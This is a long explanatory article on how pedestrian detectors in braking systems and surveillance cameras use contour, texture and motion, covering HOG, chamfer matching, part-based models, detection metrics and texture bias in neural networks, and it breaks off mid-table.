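# Pedestrian recognition by contour and movement in road and surveillance cameras, and why it can be fooled

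## What the cameras have to do, and with what information

Pedestrian recognition software automatically finds people in camera images. Car makers use it for pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when the software predicts a collision with a person. Operators of stations, streets and industrial sites use it to count people, raise an alarm when someone enters a closed area, or search recordings for one individual. In both settings, the software uses the outline of the body, the texture inside that outline (fine surface detail such as folds and prints in clothing) and the way the body moves.

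The word "recognition" covers four tasks, and engineers usually build and test the systems for them separately. Detection determines whether a person is in the image, and where. Tracking links the detections of one person from frame to frame. Identification determines who the person is. The last task is deciding whether to brake, sound an alarm, or do nothing. A surveillance system may carry out all four, but a car doesn't need to identify anyone because it has to stop for whoever is in the road.

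### One pedestrian, from pixels to brakes

Suppose an adult 1.8 metres tall steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead of a car doing 55 km/h. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, a study now more than a decade old, worked out what a car camera of 640 by 480 pixels records in such a case. The height of a person in the image, $h$, depends on the real height $H$, the distance $d$ and the focal length $f$ of the lens measured in pixels (about 1,000 for their camera):

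$$h \approx \frac{Hf}{d}$$

At 60 metres the pedestrian is 30 pixels tall and about 12 wide, roughly a tenth of one percent of the image, and the car is four seconds away. When the figure is 80 pixels tall, 1.5 seconds remain. Below 30 pixels, even the people who labelled the images had trouble identifying pedestrians. Newer cameras have more pixels, so pedestrians appear at these sizes from farther away, but their height in pixels still halves each time the distance doubles.

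The detector, the program that draws boxes around people, processes this image first. *Human Detection*, a set of university lecture slides by Mori, describes the classic method: the program slides a window across the image at many sizes, scores the contents of each window, and reduces overlapping high-scoring windows to a single box. Many newer detectors don't use a sliding window, but they also output scored boxes. At 30 frames a second, the camera records about 75 frames as the car approaches from 60 metres to 22.5, so the tracker has up to 75 boxes to join into one track. From the track, the software can estimate how fast the pedestrian is moving sideways and whether they will end up in front of the car. If so, it brakes. A surveillance camera over the same crossing might instead send the track to a gait recognition program, which identifies individuals by their walk.

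American regulation puts numbers on the braking step. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, from the online edition of the federal rules, requires a car to stop short of a walking mannequin at any test speed from 10 to 60 km/h. The test run starts at a distance that the car would cover in four seconds. In one version the mannequin starts four metres to the side of the car's centreline and walks at 5 km/h, so it needs about three seconds to arrive there. Braking from 60 km/h takes some 14 metres even if the tyres use all the grip of the dry test track, which means that the brakes must be fully on about 0.8 seconds before the predicted impact. Detection, tracking and decision therefore have a little over two seconds of visible walking to work with. (This is rough arithmetic and ignores the time that brake pressure takes to build.)

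The tests take place in daylight and in near-total darkness (0.2 lux or less), with low beams and with high beams. Some scenarios are tested only in daylight, including what looks like the hardest one, in which a child walks out from behind parked cars. None of the tests include rain or fog.

### Two settings, two kinds of cost

A road camera moves with the car, so the whole image shifts from frame to frame, and the system has one brief opportunity to detect each pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, but false braking is also a problem, and the American standard limits it. A car at 80 km/h must not brake sharply for a steel plate lying flat on the road or for a gap between two parked cars. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports a federal investigation of certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. In some cases the truck stopped completely in its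 lane.

How to keep both misses and false alarms low is still disputed. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, describes a lawsuit in which the car makers' association calls the US automatic emergency braking standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. The association also warns of cars that behave erratically, presumably because a system tuned never to miss would brake too readily. On 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which wrote the standard, proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited tests in which systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light. Land Line presents the extension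 as settled, although it is only a proposal.

A surveillance camera is usually fixed, so the background hardly changes and movement is much easier to pick out. A person the detector misses in one frame will often be detected in the next. But hours of nearly empty video give the software a great many chances to mistake a shadow or a sign for a person, and a guard has to check every alarm. Evidence from live use can be weak. France tested software analysis of public camera images under its law for the Paris Olympics, and the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it, although the police and transport operators who used it were pleased.

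### What each kind of camera records

A visible-light camera measures the light that reaches each pixel during a short exposure and delivers complete frames at a fixed rate, often 30 a second. In good light, the frames show outline, texture and colour, but movement has to be inferred from the differences between them. At night, the outline is the first to be lost, because a black coat against a black road has no visible edge and a longer exposure blurs anything that moves.

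Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off as infrared radiation. A warm body against a cool street has a clear outline even without headlights, and movement shows up between frames as it does in visible light. Printed texture mostly disappears because dye barely changes the temperature of cloth. The outline also mostly disappears when the surroundings are about as warm as the person, for instance beside a sunlit wall in summer.

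An event camera has no frames. Each pixel stores a brightness level and compares the incoming light with it continuously. When the difference passes a threshold, the pixel puts out an event, which consists of its position $(x, y)$, the time $t$ and a sign $p$ for brighter or darker, and then it resets the stored level. *Event Camera Guided Visual Media Restoration & 3D Reconstruction* (2025) writes the condition as

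$$\Delta L(x,y,t) = p \cdot C, \qquad p \in \{-1,+1\}$$

where $L$ is brightness and $C$ the threshold. Brightness here runs on a logarithmic scale, as *Event-based vision on FPGAs* (2024) notes, so the pixel responds to proportions. With $C$ at 0.2, to take a round figure, a rise of about 22 percent triggers an event in moonlight and at noon alike. *Event-based Vision* (2019) gives a range between the darkest and brightest usable light of more than 120 decibels, a ratio of a million to one, against 60 decibels or a thousand to one for good frame cameras. The delay is below a millisecond in real use.

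An event camera records mostly moving edges. When a person walks past a fixed camera, their contour and any strong lines in their clothing produce events, so the output preserves outline and movement well but fine texture only partly. If the person stops, the camera records almost no events from them. When the camera is on a moving car, the whole scene slides across the sensor, and every lamp post produces events along with the pedestrian. Flashing lights can also flood the sensor with data.

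### Scores, misses and false alarms

A box is a rectangle that the detector draws around a supposed person. Its score expresses how strongly the contents match what the detector treats as a person. The score is normally between 0 and 1, but it is not necessarily a probability. The system discards any box that scores below the confidence threshold.

To grade a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. They measure the overlap of two boxes $b$ and $g$ as the area that the boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together ("intersection over union"):

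$$\text{IoU}(b,g) = \frac{\text{area}(b \cap g)}{\text{area}(b \cup g)}$$

A person usually counts as found if this value reaches 0.5. This threshold is more lenient than it sounds for large figures but strict for small ones. If two boxes are the same size, a sideways error of one third of their width lowers the overlap to exactly 0.5. For the 12-pixel-wide pedestrian at 60 metres, that error is four pixels.

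A hand-drawn box without a partner is a miss, and a detector's box without a partner is a false alarm. Each person can match only one box. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), for example, the highest-scoring box counts as the match and any further box on the same person counts as a false alarm. Three ratios follow:

- Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the people present that the detector found.
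- The miss rate is the share that it failed to find, so it equals one minus recall.

All of them depend on the threshold. Suppose a street scene contains five people, and the detector outputs the seven boxes below. It draws no box around the fifth person, who is sitting in deep shade.

| What is in the box | Score | Kept at 0.75? | Kept at 0.25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman on the pavement | 0.95 | yes | yes |
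| Man at the crossing | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| Figure on a poster | 0.62 | no | yes |
| Child half hidden by a car | 0.55 | no | yes |
| Litter bin | 0.38 | no | yes |
| Distant man in a dark coat | 0.31 | no | yes |
| Tree trunk | 0.27 | no | yes |

At a threshold of 0.75, the system keeps two boxes, both correct. Precision is 100 percent, but recall is only 40 percent because three of the five people are missing. With the same detector and scores, a threshold of 0.25 keeps all seven boxes. Recall rises to 80 percent, but three of the boxes are false alarms, so precision falls to 57 percent. The system still misses the person in the shade, and no threshold can change that because none of the seven boxes contains that person.

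For this reason, a miss rate means little without its threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose and occlusion affect detection, reports results at four thresholds from 0 to 0.75. Another common practice, described in *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), is to vary the threshold, plot the miss rate against the number of false alarms per image, and average the miss rate along the curve. Claims that a garment hides its wearer also depend on the threshold. A shirt that lowers the child's score from 0.55 to 0.45 defeats a system with a threshold of 0.5 but not one set at 0.25. An attack success rate, the share of test cases in which a designed pattern works, therefore needs a stated threshold.

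Measuring false alarms per image also obscures how quickly they accumulate. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 per image as a reasonable working point in practice. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a study of person detection for farm machinery, converts such figures into rates over time. At 7.5 frames a second, 0.1 per image is nearly one false alarm every second, and 0.001 is about one every two minutes. Even the stricter setting produces about 650 false boxes a day from one camera running continuously, and 65,000 from a site with a hundred cameras, which is too many for control room staff to check. There would be fewer separate alarms, because the detector can mistake the same litter bin for a person in many consecutive frames, and a tracker can treat those boxes as one object.

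Misses also repeat, and this matters more on the road. A detector misses the same people again and again because what makes them hard to detect, such as a dark coat, is present in every frame. Dollár and colleagues found that 19 percent of the pedestrians in their Los Angeles street video were at least partly hidden in every frame in which they appeared. A per-frame average does not reveal this repetition. If a detector missed one pedestrian in five, independently in every frame, the chance of ten misses in a row would be one in ten million, and braking systems would hardly ever fail.

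### How people recognise a walker

Human vision is a useful comparison because it can recognize a person from very little information. In 1973 the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson published experiments with what researchers now call point-light displays, in which moving dots mark a person's main joints and everything else is dark. A still frame looks like scattered dots, but once the dots move, observers see someone walking, usually within a fraction of a second. Psychologists call the pattern biological motion. Mori adds that observers can recognize it even among dots unrelated to the walker.

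A point-light display shows a walking person as a dozen or so moving points, with no contour or texture. The only cue is how the points move relative to each other, with the ankles swinging while the hips travel almost level. A detector that scores each frame separately cannot use that cue, even if it works well on still photographs.

Road-safety researchers have used the effect by placing reflective strips at pedestrians' wrists, ankles and other joints. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, cite several studies in which such strips made people more conspicuous to drivers at night, but the strips did not help the braking systems they tested. Human drivers are still not safe in the dark, when nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen.

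### Accident, variation and interference

A system may fail to respond to a person because of an accidental equipment fault, such as mud on the lens or a camera knocked out of line. The system can often detect these faults itself, and the American braking standard requires cars to check for them continuously and warn the driver.

Natural variation is harder to catch, because the system is working as built. It fails, without anyone intending it to, because someone looks different from the people in the images and tests used to develop it. The person may be crouching, carrying an umbrella, or wearing a long coat or reflective jacket. Kidd and Spivey suspect that official testing contributes to the problem, since a mannequin built to one specification may encourage software that fits the mannequin too closely.

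Targeted interference means that someone has searched for an appearance that makes a model fail. The clearest case is an adversarial pattern, a print or shape computed for that purpose. Testing a detector on a large and varied enough sample of pedestrians gives a fair estimate of how often natural variation causes a miss. A low miss rate in that test does not limit how often an attacker succeeds, because he searches for a rare appearance that works and then wears it every time. Likewise, a computed pattern that defeats a detector in a laboratory does not show how often everyday clothes do.

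Intent separates an attack from natural variation. A pedestrian who puts on reflective strips wants to be seen, so if a car then fails to brake, the cause is natural variation, even if the detector's scores look the same as after a successful attack.

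## Finding a person by outline: edges, gradients and templates

Before neural networks took over pedestrian detection in the 2010s, engineers chose by hand which properties of an image a detector should use. To detect people, they mostly chose the contour, because the shape of the head, shoulders and legs varies much less than the colour and pattern of clothing. These older detectors are the clearest examples of how recognition by contour works and fails, because a person can trace their calculations from the pixels to the final score, which is hardly possible with a neural network.

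### Matching a library of outlines

The most literal method compares the image with stored human outlines, called templates. Gavrila's *Pedestrian Detection from a Moving Vehicle* describes such a system, which DaimlerChrysler was testing in an experimental car around 2000.

The program first reduces the camera image to an edge image, in which a pixel is "on" where the brightness changes sharply and "off" everywhere else. Laying a template directly over the edge image works badly, because a contour that is one pixel out of place would count as no match at all. The program therefore applies a distance transform, which replaces every pixel with its distance to the nearest edge pixel. A pixel on an edge gets the value 0, and a pixel three steps away gets 3. The program then places the template on this map of distances and averages the values under the template's points:

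$$D(T,I) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} d_I(t)$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of points in template $T$, and $d_I(t)$ is the distance from point $t$ to the nearest edge in image $I$. The average of $d_I(t)$ over the template is the chamfer distance. Wherever it falls below a threshold $\theta$, the program marks a possible pedestrian.

A slightly misplaced template still gets a fairly low average, so the program can search coarsely first and refine later. Gavrila's library held about 1,250 pedestrian shapes, and mirror images doubled the number. He had the program group similar shapes under a prototype, and similar prototypes under a coarser one. If a prototype matched badly at some place in the image, the program skipped every shape under it there. To guarantee that no match gets lost this way, the threshold for a prototype $p$ has to be generous:

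$$\theta_p = \tau + \delta_p + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu\sigma$$

The first term is the mismatch the engineer tolerates even at the correct position. The second is the largest distance between the prototype and any template under it, and the third is half the diagonal of a square in the search grid. In practice, Gavrila used tighter thresholds and accepted some misses for speed. The search ran about a thousand times faster than trying every template at every position.

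On 900 images without much occlusion, outline matching found 60 to 90 percent of the pedestrians, with a handful of false alarms per image. A second program checked the brightness pattern inside each box. It removed about 90 percent of the false alarms but also 15 percent of the correctly detected pedestrians, leaving a combined detection rate of roughly 50 to 75 percent. So even in fairly easy images, the contour alone did not separate people from background well enough.

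Gavrila thought a 50 percent rate in single images might be tolerable once a tracker combined several frames, but misses tend to repeat from frame to frame. The prototype also processed only about one image a second, or three when stereo cameras narrowed the search, so a car four seconds from a pedestrian would have had four to twelve attempts to detect the person.

Later vehicle systems relied less on the outline alone. *Multi-cue Pedestrian Detection and Tracking from a Moving Vehicle* (Gavrila and Munder, 2007) combined several kinds of evidence. *Stereo-Based Pedestrian Detection for Collision-Avoidance Applications* (Nedevschi, Bota and Tomiuc, 2009) kept chamfer matching but used stereo depth to find candidates and set the template's size.

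### Histograms of oriented gradients

Making an edge image requires an early decision about whether each pixel belongs to an edge, and any edge missed at this stage is lost. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs avoided that decision in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). Their method, usually shortened to HOG, summarises the strength and direction of every gradient in a descriptor, a list of numbers that represents part of the image.

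Ramalingam, in *Human detection using histogram of oriented gradients*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the computation. It starts from a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high, in which a person is typically about 96 pixels tall. After an adjustment of the brightness scale, the program subtracts the left neighbour of each pixel from the right one, and the upper neighbour from the lower one. Suppose the left and right neighbours have brightness 60 and 120, and the upper and lower ones 90 and 115. Then:

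$$I_x = 120 - 60 = 60, \qquad I_y = 115 - 90 = 25$$

$$\text{size} = \sqrt{60^2 + 25^2} = 65, \qquad \text{angle} = \arctan\frac{25}{60} \approx 22.6^\circ$$

The gradient points across the edge, so an upright edge such as the side of the torso has an angle near zero.

Next, the program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and makes a histogram for each cell. The histogram has nine bins, each covering 20 degrees. Every pixel adds a vote equal to the size of its gradient, and the program splits the vote between the two nearest bins. The pixel above lies between the bins centred on 10 and 30 degrees, about 63 percent of the way to the second. It therefore adds 24 to the first bin and 41 to the second. (The full method also shares votes between neighbouring cells.)

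The bins stop at 180 degrees because opposite directions count as the same, so a dark coat against a pale wall produces the same histogram as a pale coat against a dark wall. Ramalingam lists 18 bins over the full 360 degrees for cars and buses.

The last step is contrast normalisation. The program takes a block of two by two cells, joins their four histograms into a list $v$ of 36 numbers, and divides the list by its overall length:

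$$v \leftarrow \frac{v}{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero in empty blocks. If the light fades and every gradient in the block halves, the normalised numbers hardly change.

Blocks overlap, because the program moves the block by one cell at a time. The window is 8 cells wide and 16 high, so a block two cells wide fits in 7 positions across and 15 down:

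$$7 \times 15 \times 36 = 3{,}780$$

Most cells belong to four blocks and so appear four times in the descriptor, each time measured against different neighbours.

### From descriptor to detector

A linear classifier turns the 3,780 numbers into one score. It multiplies each number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{3780} w_i x_i + b$$

Dalal and Triggs used a support vector machine, a training method that looks for the weights separating windows with people from those without by the widest margin. The natural threshold for a window's score is zero, but Ramalingam suggests about 0.4 to avoid false alarms. The scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

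The weights show which parts of the window matter. Ramalingam reports that the most important cells contain the main human contours, especially around the head, shoulders and feet. According to Mori, the blocks just outside the contour matter most, and vertical gradients inside the body lower the score.

The sliding window moves one cell at a time and stays the same size, so the program shrinks the image to find larger people. In a 640 by 480 image, the window has 3,285 positions before any shrinking. To stay at 0.1 false alarms per image, the classifier can make only about one error in 33,000 windows, even before counting the shrunken images. Most random background windows are too easy to train it well for this. After a first round of training, the engineers run the detector on images without people and train it again on its false alarms. This second round cuts false alarms by about a factor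 of ten, according to Mori.

The descriptor separated people from background almost perfectly on an existing database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so Dalal and Triggs introduced a harder one, INRIA, with more than 1,800 annotated images of people in varied poses and settings. Mori lists a version with 1,208 people for training and 566 for testing. On INRIA, the method produced between ten and a hundred times fewer false alarms than earlier descriptors.

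Dalal and Triggs also varied each step of the computation. The table combines their conclusions with figures from Mori's slides.

| Design choice | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Smoothing the image before taking gradients | Harmful: going from heavy smoothing to none cut false alarms tenfold |
| Number of direction bins | Going from four to nine cut false alarms tenfold |
| Precision of position | Fairly coarse cells worked well |
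| Normalisation | Strong local normalisation was essential |
| Overlapping blocks | Better results, but a longer descriptor |

The detector needs sharp gradients and precise edge directions, but only approximate edge positions. This suits people, whose arms and legs shift by a few pixels from one photograph to the next while the sides of the body stay roughly upright.

These comparisons used cropped windows, and results on windows can be a poor guide to results on whole images. Dollár and colleagues ran sixteen existing detectors, most of them from the next generation, on street video and found them weak on small and partly hidden people. Most of these detectors were designed for pedestrians at least 80 pixels tall, but 69 percent of the pedestrians in the video were between 30 and 80 pixels tall. With the camera in that study, an adult fills the HOG window when about 19 metres away, a distance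 a car at 55 km/h covers in 1.2 seconds. Finding people farther away requires enlarging the image, which adds no detail.

### Templates with movable parts

A single set of weights assumes that head, shoulders and feet appear in roughly the same cells every time. When someone takes a long stride or bends down, some of the edges move to cells with the wrong weights. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, dealt with this by letting pieces of the template move. Their model has a coarse "root" filter, which is a set of HOG weights for the whole body, and several part filters that cover smaller regions at twice the resolution. Each part has a usual position relative to the root, and moving it away from there costs points. In Mori's notation:

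$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} F_i \cdot \phi(p_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot (dx_i^2,\, dy_i^2)$$

$F_i$ holds the weights of filter $i$, and $\phi(p_i)$ the gradient histograms at its position $p_i$. $dx_i$ and $dy_i$ measure how far the part has moved, and $d_i$ sets the penalty for that movement. For each position of the root, the program chooses the best position for every part.

A filter for the lower leg might score 0.3 at its usual place and 0.9 two cells to the side, where a striding pedestrian has put the leg. If the penalty for moving the part is 0.05 times the square of the distance in cells, the moved part contributes $0.9 - 0.05 \times 4 = 0.7$. This is more than 0.3, so the program moves it. At a distance of eight cells the penalty would be 3.2, and the program would leave the part near its usual place. For bigger differences, such as front and side views of a bicycle,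 Felzenszwalb and colleagues trained several models and used the highest score.

*A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*, by Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan, reported twice the average precision of the Dalal-Triggs detector, which had won the person category of the 2006 PASCAL object recognition contest. Average precision combines the precision at different levels of recall into one number. The new system also had finer filters and a better training method, and earlier part-based models had often lost to rigid templates on difficult images, so the gain can't all be credited to the movable parts.

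Movable parts help with partial occlusion too, but less. If a parked car hides the legs, the filters for head and shoulders still contribute their full scores. But the formula adds up the scores of all the parts and has no separate setting for a hidden one, so the total falls. Dollár and colleagues found that in street video the feet were most likely to be hidden and the head least likely. This is a problem for the original HOG detector, which puts some of its largest weights on the feet.

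Speed was another problem. Mori reports that running one model on one image took about two seconds in 2008, roughly all the time a braking system has in the most demanding American test with a walking mannequin.

### Where the outline gets lost

Low contrast is a bigger problem for template matching than the formula suggests. Suppose that 80 of a template's 100 points lie one pixel from an edge, but the other 20 lie along a dark sleeve that has produced no edge against the road. If the nearest edge to those 20 points is 15 pixels away, the average distance is

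$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 15 = 3.8$$

Gavrila reports that about 80 percent of correct matches pass a threshold of 3.1 at the finest level of his library. This pedestrian would fail it, although four fifths of the outline fits almost perfectly. Capping every distance at 5 pixels would lower the average to 1.8. Gavrila describes capped measures as more robust, but he used the plain average because it was faster. In his tests, performance varied considerably with contrast.

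Gradient histograms handle a faint contour better because normalisation amplifies it, but normalisation also amplifies everything else in the block. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues demonstrated this in *HOGgles* (2013) with a photograph of a man in a dark room. The image they reconstructed from its HOG descriptor showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him that people could not make out in the photograph. Normalisation no longer helps once the contour is as weak as the camera sensor's noise.

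Strong edges inside the body have the opposite effect, because they push the contour down. Consider a simplified block in which the side of a coat has put 30 into one bin and nothing else is present. After normalisation, that bin has the value 1. Now the pedestrian puts on a bright strap, which adds 120 to another bin. The coat's contour is as visible as before, but its value drops to

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{30^2 + 120^2}} \approx 0.24$$

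The variant of normalisation that Ramalingam lists for people reduces this effect. It caps every number at 0.2 and then normalises again, which in this example brings the contour back up to about 0.71. A vertical strap can lower the score a second time, because vertical gradients inside the body have negative weights. Newer detectors don't compute this descriptor, so the example doesn't show whether reflective strips break up the outline for today's braking systems in a similar way.

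A contour can also merge with the background. When a person stands right beside a post or in front of a doorway with a strong frame, the extra edges fall in the blocks just outside the body, which matter most to the HOG classifier. In template matching, clutter causes false alarms instead. The chamfer distance rises when a template point has no image edge nearby, but not when the image contains edges that the template lacks. Where the image shows a hedge or a scaffold, almost any template has an edge close to each of its points, whether or not a person is there. Gavrila reduced the problem by also using edge direction.

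Unusual postures and loads also defeat these methods. A crouching worker, or someone carrying a mattress, may have a contour that is missing from the template library, or may produce strong edges where the people in the classifier's training examples had none. Adding examples directly helps a template library, but it also lengthens the search and gives clutter more shapes to match. A linear classifier with a single set of weights has to compromise between postures, because weights that favour an upright body cannot also favour a crouching one in the same cells.

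Objects with long upright edges, such as tree trunks and posts, cause false alarms. When Dollár and colleagues ran a HOG detector with a low threshold on street video, about half of all its detections, correct and incorrect, fell in the narrow band across the image where real pedestrians appear. Using the road's position to restrict the search to that band would save a lot of time but remove only some of the false alarms.

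### Why the false alarms look like people

Some false alarms make no sense to a human observer. In one of the examples that Vondrick and colleagues collected, a person detector responded to cherries. To find out why, they worked backwards from the descriptor. They looked for an image $x$ whose descriptor $\phi(x)$ comes as close as possible to a given descriptor $y$:

$$\phi^{-1}(y) = \arg\min_x \lVert \phi(x) - y \rVert^2$$

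Many images share nearly the same descriptor, so the equation has no single correct answer. In the best of the four methods, a program learned about a thousand small image patterns, each paired with its HOG counterpart, from around a million examples. It then expressed the descriptor as a combination of the HOG patterns and combined the matching image patterns in the same proportions.

In images reconstructed from the histograms, a part-based detector's highest-scoring false alarms looked like real people, cars and chairs. Computing the histograms had discarded the fine detail that would have identified the actual objects. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that more training data or a better classifier would probably not remove these errors.

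This is good but limited evidence about individual false alarms. The ones examined were the highest-scoring, so their descriptors were bound to resemble the detector's template. The reconstruction also draws on patterns from ordinary photographs, so it may make an ambiguous descriptor look more like a familiar object than it should.

Their second experiment tested the claim more directly by asking people to classify each window using only its reconstructed image. Each window was judged by 25 people. For chairs, they also showed people the original photographs. The results are given as average precision, where 1 is perfect.

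| Object | People, reconstructed images | Part-based detector | People, original photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 | not tested |

The row for chairs is the most convincing. People who judged the photographs almost perfectly did much worse on the reconstructions, so the reconstructions had lost a great deal of useful information. The result for pedestrians is harder to interpret, because people did worse than the detector. Vondrick and colleagues suspect that humans are too ready to see a person in an abstract drawing. They may well be right, in which case we cannot learn from this experiment how much better a perfect classifier could do with the HOG descriptor of a pedestrian.

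The descriptor also discards exact position. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues produced several different images of the same man from a single HOG descriptor. His head and an edge in the background moved slightly between images, but the descriptor stayed almost the same. Dalal and Triggs chose coarse cells to get this tolerance. It lets the detector accept small changes in posture, but also a chance arrangement of edges that only roughly resembles a body.

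### What replaced hand-designed outlines

For some years the approaches competed directly. Enzweiler and Gavrila's *Monocular Pedestrian Detection* compared four of them: HOG with a linear classifier, a combination of shape and texture, a fast method based on simple light-dark patterns, and an early neural network. Neural detectors eventually replaced all of them as the leading method. They learn from training images which features to compute, so an engineer no longer has to decide in advance to use direction and ignore fine texture. The 2015 paper by Vondrick and colleagues already attributed recent progress in object recognition to richer features of this kind.

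HOG has survived in smaller roles, such as teaching detection and serving as a baseline for newer methods. OpenCV, a free software library for image processing, has long included a ready-trained HOG person detector that runs without a graphics card. This detector can still be enough for a fixed camera with good light and upright people at a known distance. A variant of HOG for video records the direction of movement as well as of edges.

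## What learned detectors rely on: local shape, texture and context

The designers of a neural detector choose only the general layout of the calculation. Training sets the weights, often many millions of them.

### From pixels to boxes

The network first applies small filters, which are grids of weights, often three by three. At every position in the image, it multiplies each pixel by the weight over it, adds up the products and sets negative results to zero. A filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right responds to vertical edges, much like the gradient step in histograms of oriented gradients. The results for all positions form a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where the filter matched. The network computes many feature maps, and later layers combine them into new ones.

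A cell in the first feature map depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. This area, called the receptive field, soon grows much faster because the network also shrinks the maps between layers. In deep layers it can extend well beyond a small pedestrian, and the numbers that describe the person then also carry information about the road, kerb and parked cars. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, give this mixing as one reason why detectors come to depend on the background.

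Many detectors keep feature maps at several scales. If each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, a 640 by 480 image becomes a map of 80 by 60 cells, and the pedestrian at 60 metres is about four cells tall and one and a half wide. If each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, the same person is smaller than one cell.

The network produces candidates from these maps in one of three common ways. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, one part of the network proposes regions that may contain an object, and another part examines each region. One-stage detectors, such as most of the YOLO family, predict boxes directly from the cells of the feature maps. DETR-type detectors start from a fixed number of queries, often a few hundred. Each query is a list of numbers learned in training. The network updates it with information from across the feature maps, then converts it into either one box or "no object".

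For each candidate, the network computes a number $z$ for the class "person". Many detectors turn it into a score between 0 and 1 with

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so that $z = 1.5$ gives a score of 0.82 and $z = -1.2$ gives 0.23.

The network also corrects the position of the box. In the classic version it starts from a rough box with centre $(x_a, y_a)$, width $w_a$ and height $h_a$, and predicts four corrections:

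$$x = x_a + w_a t_x, \quad y = y_a + h_a t_y, \quad w = w_a e^{t_w}, \quad h = h_a e^{t_h}$$

If the rough box is 16 pixels wide and 40 tall, $t_x = 0.25$ moves its centre four pixels to the right, and $t_w = t_h = -0.29$ shrinks it to about 12 by 30 pixels, the size of the distant pedestrian.

Several candidate boxes usually land on the same person. The program keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. This step, called non-maximum suppression, can also delete a correct box for a second person. If the overlap limit is 0.5 and two people of equal size stand one behind the other, shifted sideways by less than a third of their width, only one box remains. Most DETR-type detectors skip this step because their training assigns each person to exactly one query and penalises the other queries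 for detecting the same person.

During training, the program compares its boxes and scores with hand-made labels and changes the weights to reduce the error. The error depends only on how well they match, so the detector can learn any pattern that helps separate people from everything else in the training images, including a handbag or a strip of pavement under the feet. Nobody specifies these cues, and the detector has millions of weights, too many for researchers to read the cues from them directly. Researchers instead measure the cues by changing images and observing how the scores change.

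### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known measurements were made on image classifiers, networks that name the main object in a picture without locating it. These measurements are relevant to detectors because many detectors are built on a classifier's feature maps. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether classifiers identify objects by shape, as most researchers then assumed, or by surface texture.

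They first showed people and networks black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but they had never encountered drawings in training, so the result could simply reflect unfamiliar images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures in which the two cues disagree. A style-transfer program repainted photographs of objects with the surface of other things, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. From 160 object pictures and 48 textures in 16 categories they made 1,280 such images. People saw each one for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of the 16 categories. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

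$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People chose the shape in 95.9 percent of these answers. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it in 22.1 percent, and three other networks chose it in 17 to 43 percent.

The networks could learn to favour texture because classifying the photographs in ImageNet, the labelled collection on which all four were trained, does not require much knowledge of whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its first five guesses 70 percent of the time, against 93 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. When they trained ResNet-50 on the same photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, texture no longer indicated the category, and the network's shape share rose from 22 to 81 percent.

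They also used these networks in a Faster R-CNN detector. Its accuracy was 70.7 with the network trained on ordinary photographs, 70.6 with the one trained only on repainted ones, and 75.1 with the one trained on both and then again on ordinary ones. They take the gain as a sign that shape is the better basis for detection. But training on repainted photographs alone brought no gain, so more varied training images may explain the improvement to 75.1 equally well.

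### Removing one cue at a time

A forced choice between two cues shows which one a network follows when they conflict, but not how much it relies on either. A classifier might recognise nearly every cat from its outline alone, yet still label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as "elephant". Burgert and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and instead tested networks by weakening one cue while keeping the others as intact as possible.

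To remove global shape, the researchers cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shape, such as an ear or the curve of a wheel. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths fine surface detail but preserves strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the images to greyscale. They then divided the accuracy on the altered images by the accuracy on the originals.

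| Who or what classified the images | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
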